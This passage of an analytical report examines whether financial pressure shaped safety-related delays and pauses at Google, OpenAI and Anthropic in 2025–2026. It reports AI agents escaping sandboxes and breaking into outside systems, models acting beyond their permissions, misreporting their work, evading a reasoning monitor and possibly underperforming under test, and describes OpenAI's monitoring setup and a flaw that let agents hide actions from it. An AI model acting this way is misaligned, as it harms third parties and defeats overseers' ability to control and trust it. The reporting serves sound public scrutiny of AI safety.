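Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion that quarter, and search brought in $63.4 billion of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made operating losses. If investors refused to buy Alphabet's shares or bonds, the company could build fewer data centers and keep running, although its commitments limit how quickly it could cut back. OpenAI would eventually run out of cash if investors stopped funding it. Alphabet resembles the company in the earlier worked example that can refinance its shortfall at almost no cost.

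Shareholders can still put pressure on Google. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in late trading after the October results, erasing over $280 billion of market value. Gerut quoted a portfolio manager who described fears of AI "cannibalizing the franchise" because search revenue was growing more slowly. Google had rushed out its chatbot Bard in 2023 over the same fear, when it had no trouble paying its bills.

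### Deep Think, Genie 3 and Sec-Gemini

In May 2025, Google presented Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google said it was delaying the release to take extra time for safety evaluations and would let trusted testers try the model first. It opened Deep Think to subscribers to its $250-a-month Ultra plan 73 days later, on August 1, as Ammon News reported.

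Google seems to have done real safety work on Deep Think. In the model card it published at launch, it reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the $250 price of access had little to do with safety, since it would not keep out a terrorist. Google more likely limited the model to Ultra subscribers because of cost, as parallel reasoning uses a lot of computing power.

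Google also kept back a slower, stronger version that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It gave that version to a group of mathematicians, while subscribers got one that was "faster and more optimized for daily use", according to a post by Google's Logan Kilpatrick that Willison reproduced. Google seems to have limited this release, too, because of cost and speed.

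Genie 3 generates a virtual world that a user can walk around in. Google announced it in August 2025 as a limited research preview for a small group of academics and creators, saying it wanted their feedback while it worked out the risks and how to reduce them. Google also listed many ordinary shortcomings, including that the worlds lasted only a few minutes and users could do little in them. Ultra subscribers in the United States got a version in January 2026, nearly six months after the announcement. Genie 3 was mainly an unfinished product, and delaying it put no existing revenue at risk.

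The limit on Sec-Gemini v1 had even less to do with danger, because the release was a trial of a research tool. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025) announced the experimental cybersecurity model in April 2025, and Google planned to offer it free to a few dozen organizations. Burzstein told CyberScoop that the team wanted to find out how people would use it, whether it worked for them and where it failed.

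### The hacking models of 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting who could use their models for hacking. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* called this "selective access", a way to control dangerous abilities while still selling them. Google adopted the same approach on July 21 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds software flaws, checks whether attackers could exploit them and writes fixes. Only governments and trusted partners could use it, and Google published no price, selection criteria or date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

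On September 2 Google turned this into a formal scheme, the Fairwind Program, with a newer model called Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. More than 650 organizations took part. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, set out the conditions:

- Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others depend on.
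- A participating organization may give access only to its own staff in cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.
- It must protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication.

Google said it did this to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers could use similar models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the same abilities as an "equally powerful threat" in the wrong hands.

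Cost is a poor explanation for this restriction, because Flash models are small and Flynn advertised this one as running at a fraction of the cost of a large frontier model. A chip shortage would have given Google more reason to ration its large models. The program still has a commercial side, since it gives some Google Cloud customers a tool they can't get elsewhere. Other Cloud customers could use CodeMender, Google's system for repairing code, with its publicly available models. Like OpenAI with its permissive models for verified defenders, Google gave up sales of a specialist product and kept selling the general one.

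### Thirteen days with Gemini 4 Argon

Holding back Gemini 4 Argon was more expensive. Google announced the model on September 30, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that, by VentureBeat's count, it led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts. Google had good reason to sell Argon at once, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only eight days earlier. But Google first gave the model only to Fairwind members and its own staff, thousands of whom were already using it.

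Both groups received a version without the safeguards against hacking. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google said it needed a phased approach to release such a capable model safely and was still adjusting the safeguards based on testers' feedback. Google was also strengthening protections against hacking and weapons development, and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

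Google probably waited those 13 days mainly because the safeguards weren't finished. A chip shortage explains the delay less well, because Google planned to sell Argon at half price at first, and a company that can't serve all its customers rarely starts with a discount. According to Zorz, the initial price would be $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The government's process may also have affected the date, in which case the wait was only partly Google's choice.

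The delay can't have cost Alphabet much. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $4.3 billion in 13 days. If Argon would have raised the 13-day figure by 5%, Google gave up about $220 million, less than 0.2% of Alphabet's quarterly revenue. Some of those sales probably came two weeks later.

At the end of October, Google released another new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to trusted defenders, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026). Like the Flash Cyber models, it was built for cyber defense.

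### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model. Within a week, it was free to use in the Gemini app. Google did not publish a model card, its term for a system card, until 22 days after the release, on April 16. The document was only six pages, and outside experts complained that it said too little about dangerous abilities. Google published more detail at the end of the month.

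Google's late safety reports fell short of its earlier commitments. In 2023 it agreed with the White House to publish reports on its significant new models, including the results of safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in promising to assess severe risks before deploying a model, and to be open about how it did so and which outsiders were involved.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers from several parties and both houses of Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. The campaign group PauseAI organized it, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defense secretary. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to say which government bodies and other outsiders had tested each model and when.

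Google first replied in April, when Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". Google planned to release the model in a limited way, gather feedback and publish a model card once the model was generally available. Doshi said the company had already tested it for safety. In August, Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

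If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time but published the report late. A late report is less serious than a missing test, and nothing published shows that the model caused severe harm in those weeks. But outsiders couldn't check the tests while people were already using the model, and a model that anyone can use for free isn't meaningfully limited. Google's executives had relied on the same label before they launched Bard. If a company can postpone its report by choosing a label, its promise to publish doesn't constrain it much when a rival is close behind.

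Google did better with later models. It published the model cards for Deep Think (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) on the day each model was released. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was far more thorough, with more than 90 pages covering weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and separate sections on external tests and on whether the model deliberately underperformed when it detected that it was being tested. The report is dated October, so the Fairwind members had probably begun using Argon before the report was published, but the general public had not.

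### Delays that had nothing to do with safety

Google also missed a launch date in 2026 without citing safety. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but partners were still testing it in late July, and Google would say only that it would launch the model "as soon as it's ready". Some people attribute this delay to weak performance or a lack of infrastructure, as they do with delays at Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

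The evidence for that is stronger at Meta and xAI, which both delayed models for reasons other than safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Musk had promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but wrote in early January that the first and largest stage of its training had only just finished. xAI released it in February.

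Google's phrase could mean that the model was weak, its safeguards were unfinished or Google had too few chips. Poor performance is the most natural guess, because Google was already promoting the model's successor, Gemini 4, and an analyst asked Pichai that month how confident he was that Gemini could keep up with the best models. But this is only a guess, so the missed date shouldn't count as restraint or as proof that the model was bad.

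### Google compared with its indebted rivals

Google held back about as much as OpenAI and less than Anthropic. It restricted specialist hacking models, as OpenAI did, and kept Argon from ordinary customers for 13 days. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex out of its API for 19 days, although ChatGPT subscribers could use the model immediately. For nine weeks, Anthropic sold its best model only to selected organizations. Google took longer to release Deep Think and Genie 3, but neither was the main product its customers were waiting for. It released Gemini 3 Pro across its products on the first day, as Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

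This is mild evidence against the leverage thesis, under which the company with the most money should be more patient. It fits better with the idea that competition sets the pace for all three companies. But the lengths of the delays aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic had to develop safeguards for Mythos with no close precedent, while Google could learn from six months of other companies' experience before releasing Argon.

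Google's record over time is also evidence against the thesis. It released its main model to everyone at once in autumn 2025, when it had plenty of spare cash, but in stages a year later, when its free cash flow was negative. Financial pressure can't explain that change, but other developments could. The models had become much better at hacking, Google's rivals had made restricted access normal, and the US government had started asking to see models early. These all happened at about the same time as the change in Alphabet's cash flow, and with only one well-funded company to study, nobody can separate their effects.

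## OpenAI's training pauses and delayed Astra models, July to November 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026, and dropped another model shortly before its planned launch. It was losing almost $11 billion a quarter and, unlike Google, had no advertising profits to cover the losses. These decisions are therefore a harder test of the leverage thesis than OpenAI's earlier delays, but they are also harder to interpret because both pauses followed security failures at OpenAI.

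| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some of its training |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra goes on sale |
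| September 20 | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and OpenAI halts its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Training resumes |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra goes on sale |

### From warning to launch in 27 days

Astra is OpenAI's name for the most capable models in its GPT-6 family. In early August, tests of the first Astra model showed large gains in programming and hacking. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, limits on network access and closer monitoring, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

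Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. But OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

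OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Models can often run code during this kind of training, so a skilled model gets many chances to do something nobody intended.

OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, along with a significant amount of other Astra work, which engineers had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

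OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most urgent cases, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

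Despite all this, some work on Astra continued. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had worked out the necessary safeguards. It arguably kept that promise as worded, because it listed safeguards on the day of the warning and allowed only work that complied with them. It did not meet a stricter reading of the promise as a commitment to stop completely.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The company said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release. That could make the rules stricter, but the timing is somewhat suspicious because the rules for Critical models had only just begun to cost OpenAI money.

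The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, 27 days after the warning, and the model went on general sale that week. By comparison, Anthropic had taken nine weeks between restricting Mythos and selling a version with safeguards. OpenAI had started strengthening its security in July, but 27 days was still a short time to build and test protections for a level of danger that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

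### Eleven days in September

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was testing on a search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers stepped in about three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models but kept ChatGPT and the service for developers running.

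The public learned of this on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that day that all use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that the halt began earlier in the week. Training resumed on October 1, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026). The stop therefore lasted at least six days, counting from the announcement, and at most 11, counting from the incident.

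OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, which has since received updates.

OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the incident happened. The agent had tried to escape even though the scoring system already penalized such escapes, so the company planned a new run with more training against straying from the task. Abandoning the old run wasted at least some of the computing power spent on it.

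This pause is better evidence of caution than the summer one. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, and its monitoring had worked, but it paused anyway. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI is unlikely to have paused to please the White House.

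OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold in August, and no published account gives a date for it. Reuters reported only that training of the most advanced models had resumed. OpenAI may have started the run before September 20, restarted it on October 1 or kept it on hold, so people outside the company don't know how long it delayed what may have been its most expensive project.

### A model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

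On September 28, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), a blog post that quotes the article, identifies them as alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, and what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, according to *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1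 Astra* (鲍), a Chinese summary of the same article. Jain said there was a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its permissions may give up too easily at an obstacle.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, though the Associated Press called this a delay. 鲍 reports that OpenAI decided never to release the model and planned to give its base model further reinforcement learning for later members of the GPT-6 family. Fifty days after the announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It may well have built the new model on that base, but the published evidence does not confirm this.

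OpenAI kept launching smaller models in the meantime. It sold GPT-6.1 Sol, and on October 26 it published its safety tests of another smaller model in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But customers who wanted a better Astra waited 17 to 47 days longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on which day in October it had intended to release it.

The wait probably cost OpenAI some sales. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion that autumn, or $137 million a day. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in mid-October and raised revenue by 5% until November 17, OpenAI would have earned roughly $230 million more. It could also have lost customers for longer, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days before the announcement. Reece wrote that the new model's price and quality had drawn some users away from OpenAI.

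The decision served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interests, since a business won't trust a programming assistant that misreports its own work. The safety tests may have kept OpenAI from selling a product that customers would have complained about.

OpenAI may also have known that a better model was close. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If executives foresaw that in September, they lost fairly little by skipping a flawed version.

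Reece suspected that OpenAI had arranged the Journal's article to lower expectations before the conference. That is plausible, but it explains the timing of the announcement better than the decision itself, because a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to say that its newest model deceived people.

### What idle chips cost

Neither pause took a product off the market, but OpenAI still had to pay for any rented chips that sat idle. It also lost training time on those chips, which delays the next model unless the company finds extra chips to catch up.

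In August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it has also acknowledged "a real competitive cost". It has not given a dollar figure for either, or said how many chips stopped or when its models would otherwise have been ready.

Its contract with Oracle allows a rough estimate. The price of $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts works out at $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $36.5 million a day. The example below makes three assumptions:

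- OpenAI already paid about this price in 2026, although the Oracle contract itself starts in 2027.
- Its suppliers charged the full rent during the pauses.
- The paused chips did nothing else.

The amounts of idle capacity are invented.

| Idle capacity | Cost per day | 14 days in summer | 11 days in September | Both pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 gigawatts | $3.7 million | $51 million | $40 million | $91 million |
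| 0.5 gigawatts | $18.3 million | $256 million | $201 million | $457 million |
| 1 gigawatt | $36.5 million | $511 million | $402 million | $913 million |

Saving electricity would hardly change these figures. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs about $1.4 million a day, or 4% of the rent.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of which row is realistic. The company spent about $54 million a day on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI spent a similar amount and a third of that capacity stood idle, it wasted about $18 million a day, as in the middle row. The true cost could easily be lower, since OpenAI kept smaller runs going and needed some of its chips to test its defenses, but it could also be higher if the halt affected more of its research.

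In the same period, OpenAI closed ChatGPT Pro, a premium subscription, to new customers because it lacked computing capacity. The pauses need not have wasted much rent if OpenAI could have switched the idle chips to serving those customers. But if the chips were unsuitable or the switch took too long, OpenAI was paying for idle machines while turning customers away.

Monitoring may eventually cost more than both pauses, because OpenAI has to pay for it as long as it keeps training dangerous models. OpenAI estimated that its new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though it cautioned that the share varies a great deal between workloads. Inference (running a model to produce output) is a large part of reinforcement learning because the model has to make so many attempts. If inference uses half a gigawatt, monitoring needs another 0.1 gigawatts, at $3.7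 million a day. After 125 days, that equals the cost of the two pauses in the middle row.

### A company that had stopped growing

The idle chips cost little compared with OpenAI's losses. Both pauses fell almost entirely in the third quarter, and the $457 million in the middle row is about 4% of that quarter's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

Slow growth was a more serious problem. In December, Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, almost three times as high as a year earlier, but that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". A figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, but Axios reported in October that it counted the full value of sales through partners, a method that Anthropic also uses.

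Those two months almost exactly match the gap between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. The missing model may have hurt OpenAI's growth when the company most needed to impress investors. But the closed Pro sign-ups and the cheaper Claude could explain the stall just as well, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the three.

OpenAI's payments to Oracle, due from 2027, average more per year than its annualized revenue in November. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the first of these payments was due within months or, at most, a little over a year. Customers would have paid for this model, unlike the open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in 2025.

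This is therefore OpenAI's best case against the leverage thesis, but it doesn't show what the company would do in a real emergency. The reported figures show how fast OpenAI was losing money but not how much cash it had left.

### Stopping after the damage

OpenAI paused training only after its agents had escaped, so it deserves limited credit for caution. Kahn reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. By late October, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters.

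The summer pause did not prevent the September incident either. Five weeks after announcing the improvements, OpenAI admitted that the agent had exposed a gap in the company's controls. The research organization Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

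Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitor. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

A critic could fairly argue that the leverage thesis is better tested by how much OpenAI chose to spend on isolating and monitoring its agents before July. OpenAI says it had not monitored every training run that used tools. The thesis predicts that a company in a hurry would save money this way, and the critic could add that two weeks of repairs afterward don't make up for it. But nothing published shows that money was the reason. OpenAI may have underestimated what its agents could do, a mistake a richer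 company could also have made. Anthropic, with more cash available, had agents that escaped from tests run by outside partners, according to 北京商报.

OpenAI could still have avoided the downsides of the pauses. It could have patched the known flaws while training continued, and in September it could have fixed the one gap and restarted the same run. Instead, it chose to stop and look for other flaws first.

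David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's departure weakens the idea that the pauses reflected a deep change at OpenAI, since he presumably knew more than outsiders about how the company made these decisions. OpenAI's reply is accurate but limited, because a company can slow down when an incident forces it to and still rush the rest of the time.

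### Courts and attorneys general

OpenAI may have paused partly to protect itself from governments. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety governance promises, including that a committee under its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release. OpenAI therefore was not completely free to put its creditors first. Its agents had also broken into other organizations' systems, and executives could expect to answer for that in court.

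Most of the lawsuits came too late to have caused the pauses directly. Florida had sued in June, but mainly over harm to children. On September 28, its attorney general reportedly asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards from a third party. OpenAI had halted training by then, and it announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the same day. Eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

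California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state argued that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so the lawsuit evidently did not make it postpone a product it considered ready.

No public order required OpenAI to stop in July or September, so the pauses were voluntary in the ordinary sense. Fear of later lawsuits may still have contributed. If so, it worked as franchise value does, by making an accident more expensive for the owners. That caution is less admirable than concern for the public, but it still counts against the leverage thesis, which predicts that the need for cash will outweigh such fears.

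Legal pressure explains the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI said most of the incidents it had disclosed involved internal models it never meant to release. Regulators had no public information about GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, and OpenAI could have launched the model with a frank system card, as it had launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February despite known weaknesses.

### What the released models can do

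OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra higher danger ratings than any model it had released before. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, where OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

GPT-6.2 Astra's behavior had improved less than its abilities. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In at least some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI relies on such monitoring to catch misbehaving agents.

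Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned". He argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them and because the dangers grow. OpenAI's decisions that autumn fit his concern, since it rejected a model that behaved worse than its predecessor and accepted one that behaved about the same. If each model only has to behave as well as the last one while becoming more capable, overall risk can keep rising even though OpenAI enforces its standard every time.

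The UK AI Security Institute tested both released Astra models on its hardest simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. It reported on December 1, 2026 that both models had taken over the network without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

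These results support OpenAI's Critical rating and show that its August warning was justified. They don't show what an ordinary customer could do, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the safety of the public release depends heavily on safeguards that OpenAI had a few weeks to prepare for GPT-6 Astra. The wait for GPT-6.2 Astra gave OpenAI more time, but its tests also showed that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse, which Mowshowitz judged only a partial remedy.

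### Asking everyone to wait

On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable.

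The statement committed OpenAI to little, since no limit applied until others agreed. A company that had fallen behind would also benefit from an agreement that slowed its competitors. But OpenAI had already acted on its interest in slowing down by pausing alone before it made the proposal.

A joint limit would also cost OpenAI less. If its rivals waited too, OpenAI would lose fewer customers to them, and its revenue would mostly be delayed rather than lost. It would still owe its suppliers rent during the delay.

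## Anthropic's postponed training run after its stock market listing, November and December 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the largest stock market listing on record, Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. OpenAI had paused its training that year after its agents escaped, but Anthropic said no incident had caused its delay, which makes the decision better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses. It is weaker evidence of how a company behaves when it is short of money, because Anthropic had far more cash than it needed to wait six weeks.

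### Eighty-one billion dollars

When Anthropic (2026) began marketing the shares on November 10, it planned to sell 825 million. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million at $83 each, above its original price range. The sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic received $79.4 billion of that before fees, and existing shareholders who sold some of their own stock received about $2 billion. Anthropic also raised $26 billion by selling shares privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

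This gave Anthropic roughly $235 billion, including the $131 billion that Mowshowitz had counted in October, before subtracting fees and whatever it had spent since. That is about a quarter of the $895 billion it has committed to spend, most of which is not due for years. Anthropic could probably have raised more, since investors had just bought more shares than it first offered, at a higher price.

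### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Nolan reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models.

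In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that safety work might reduce the company's sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that before each release, a team at Anthropic examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Shareholders who bought after reading this can't easily complain about a delay. But Anthropic decides case by case, so the prospectus doesn't oblige it to wait.

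Anthropic also gave investors a reason to want faster AI development. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without this process. Anthropic was therefore selling shares partly on the promise of something Amodei wants to slow down.

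Ordinary shareholders can't force a launch or a delay, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can outvote them. Anthropic told investors that it counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

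Much therefore depends on the people in charge. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that experts who spoke to The Verge had doubts about the trust. One of them, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that the trustees have no say in day-to-day decisions.

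Mowshowitz added that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of them own shares, so a falling share price could influence Anthropic's decisions even if no outside shareholder won a vote.

### A delayed training run and a paused release

Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the main passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. It wanted at least six more weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

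The six-week delay applied to the start of pretraining, so Anthropic did not yet have a new model to release. Some reports nevertheless described it as a delayed release, including *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The later start will probably also delay the eventual launch, but nobody can yet know by how much.

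The confusion is understandable, because Amodei's essay also disclosed a pause in releases. According to the passage Johnson quotes, Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Eadicicco's (2026) summary in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* fits this decision but not the six-week delay. The essay covered at least five separate measures.

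| Measure | What it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to pretraining | The next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pause in general releases | New frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable | 14 days after training |
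| Staff transfers | Dozens of technical staff already moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others now moving | Indefinitely for the first group |

A finished model can earn money immediately, so the pause in releases may have cost Anthropic more in the short run than the postponed training, and it would be a better test of the leverage thesis. But the passage doesn't name a model or give dates, so outsiders can't estimate the lost sales.

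The postponement applied only to the pretraining of one model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), and Anthropic's other work continued. The company could still sell Claude, improve its existing models and use the freed chips for other things.

That led a commenter on StanislavKrym's post to ask whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Amodei's statement that pretraining had been due in November also contradicts the suspicion, but Anthropic had published no schedule that outsiders could check it against. The evaluators who now work inside the company with employee-like access, including METR staff, may be able to find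 out.

Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks that summer, after two incidents that it reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in one of them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic used that pause to repair controls that had failed, as OpenAI did with its own, whereas in November, by Amodei's account, Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong.

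### Debt or impatient shareholders

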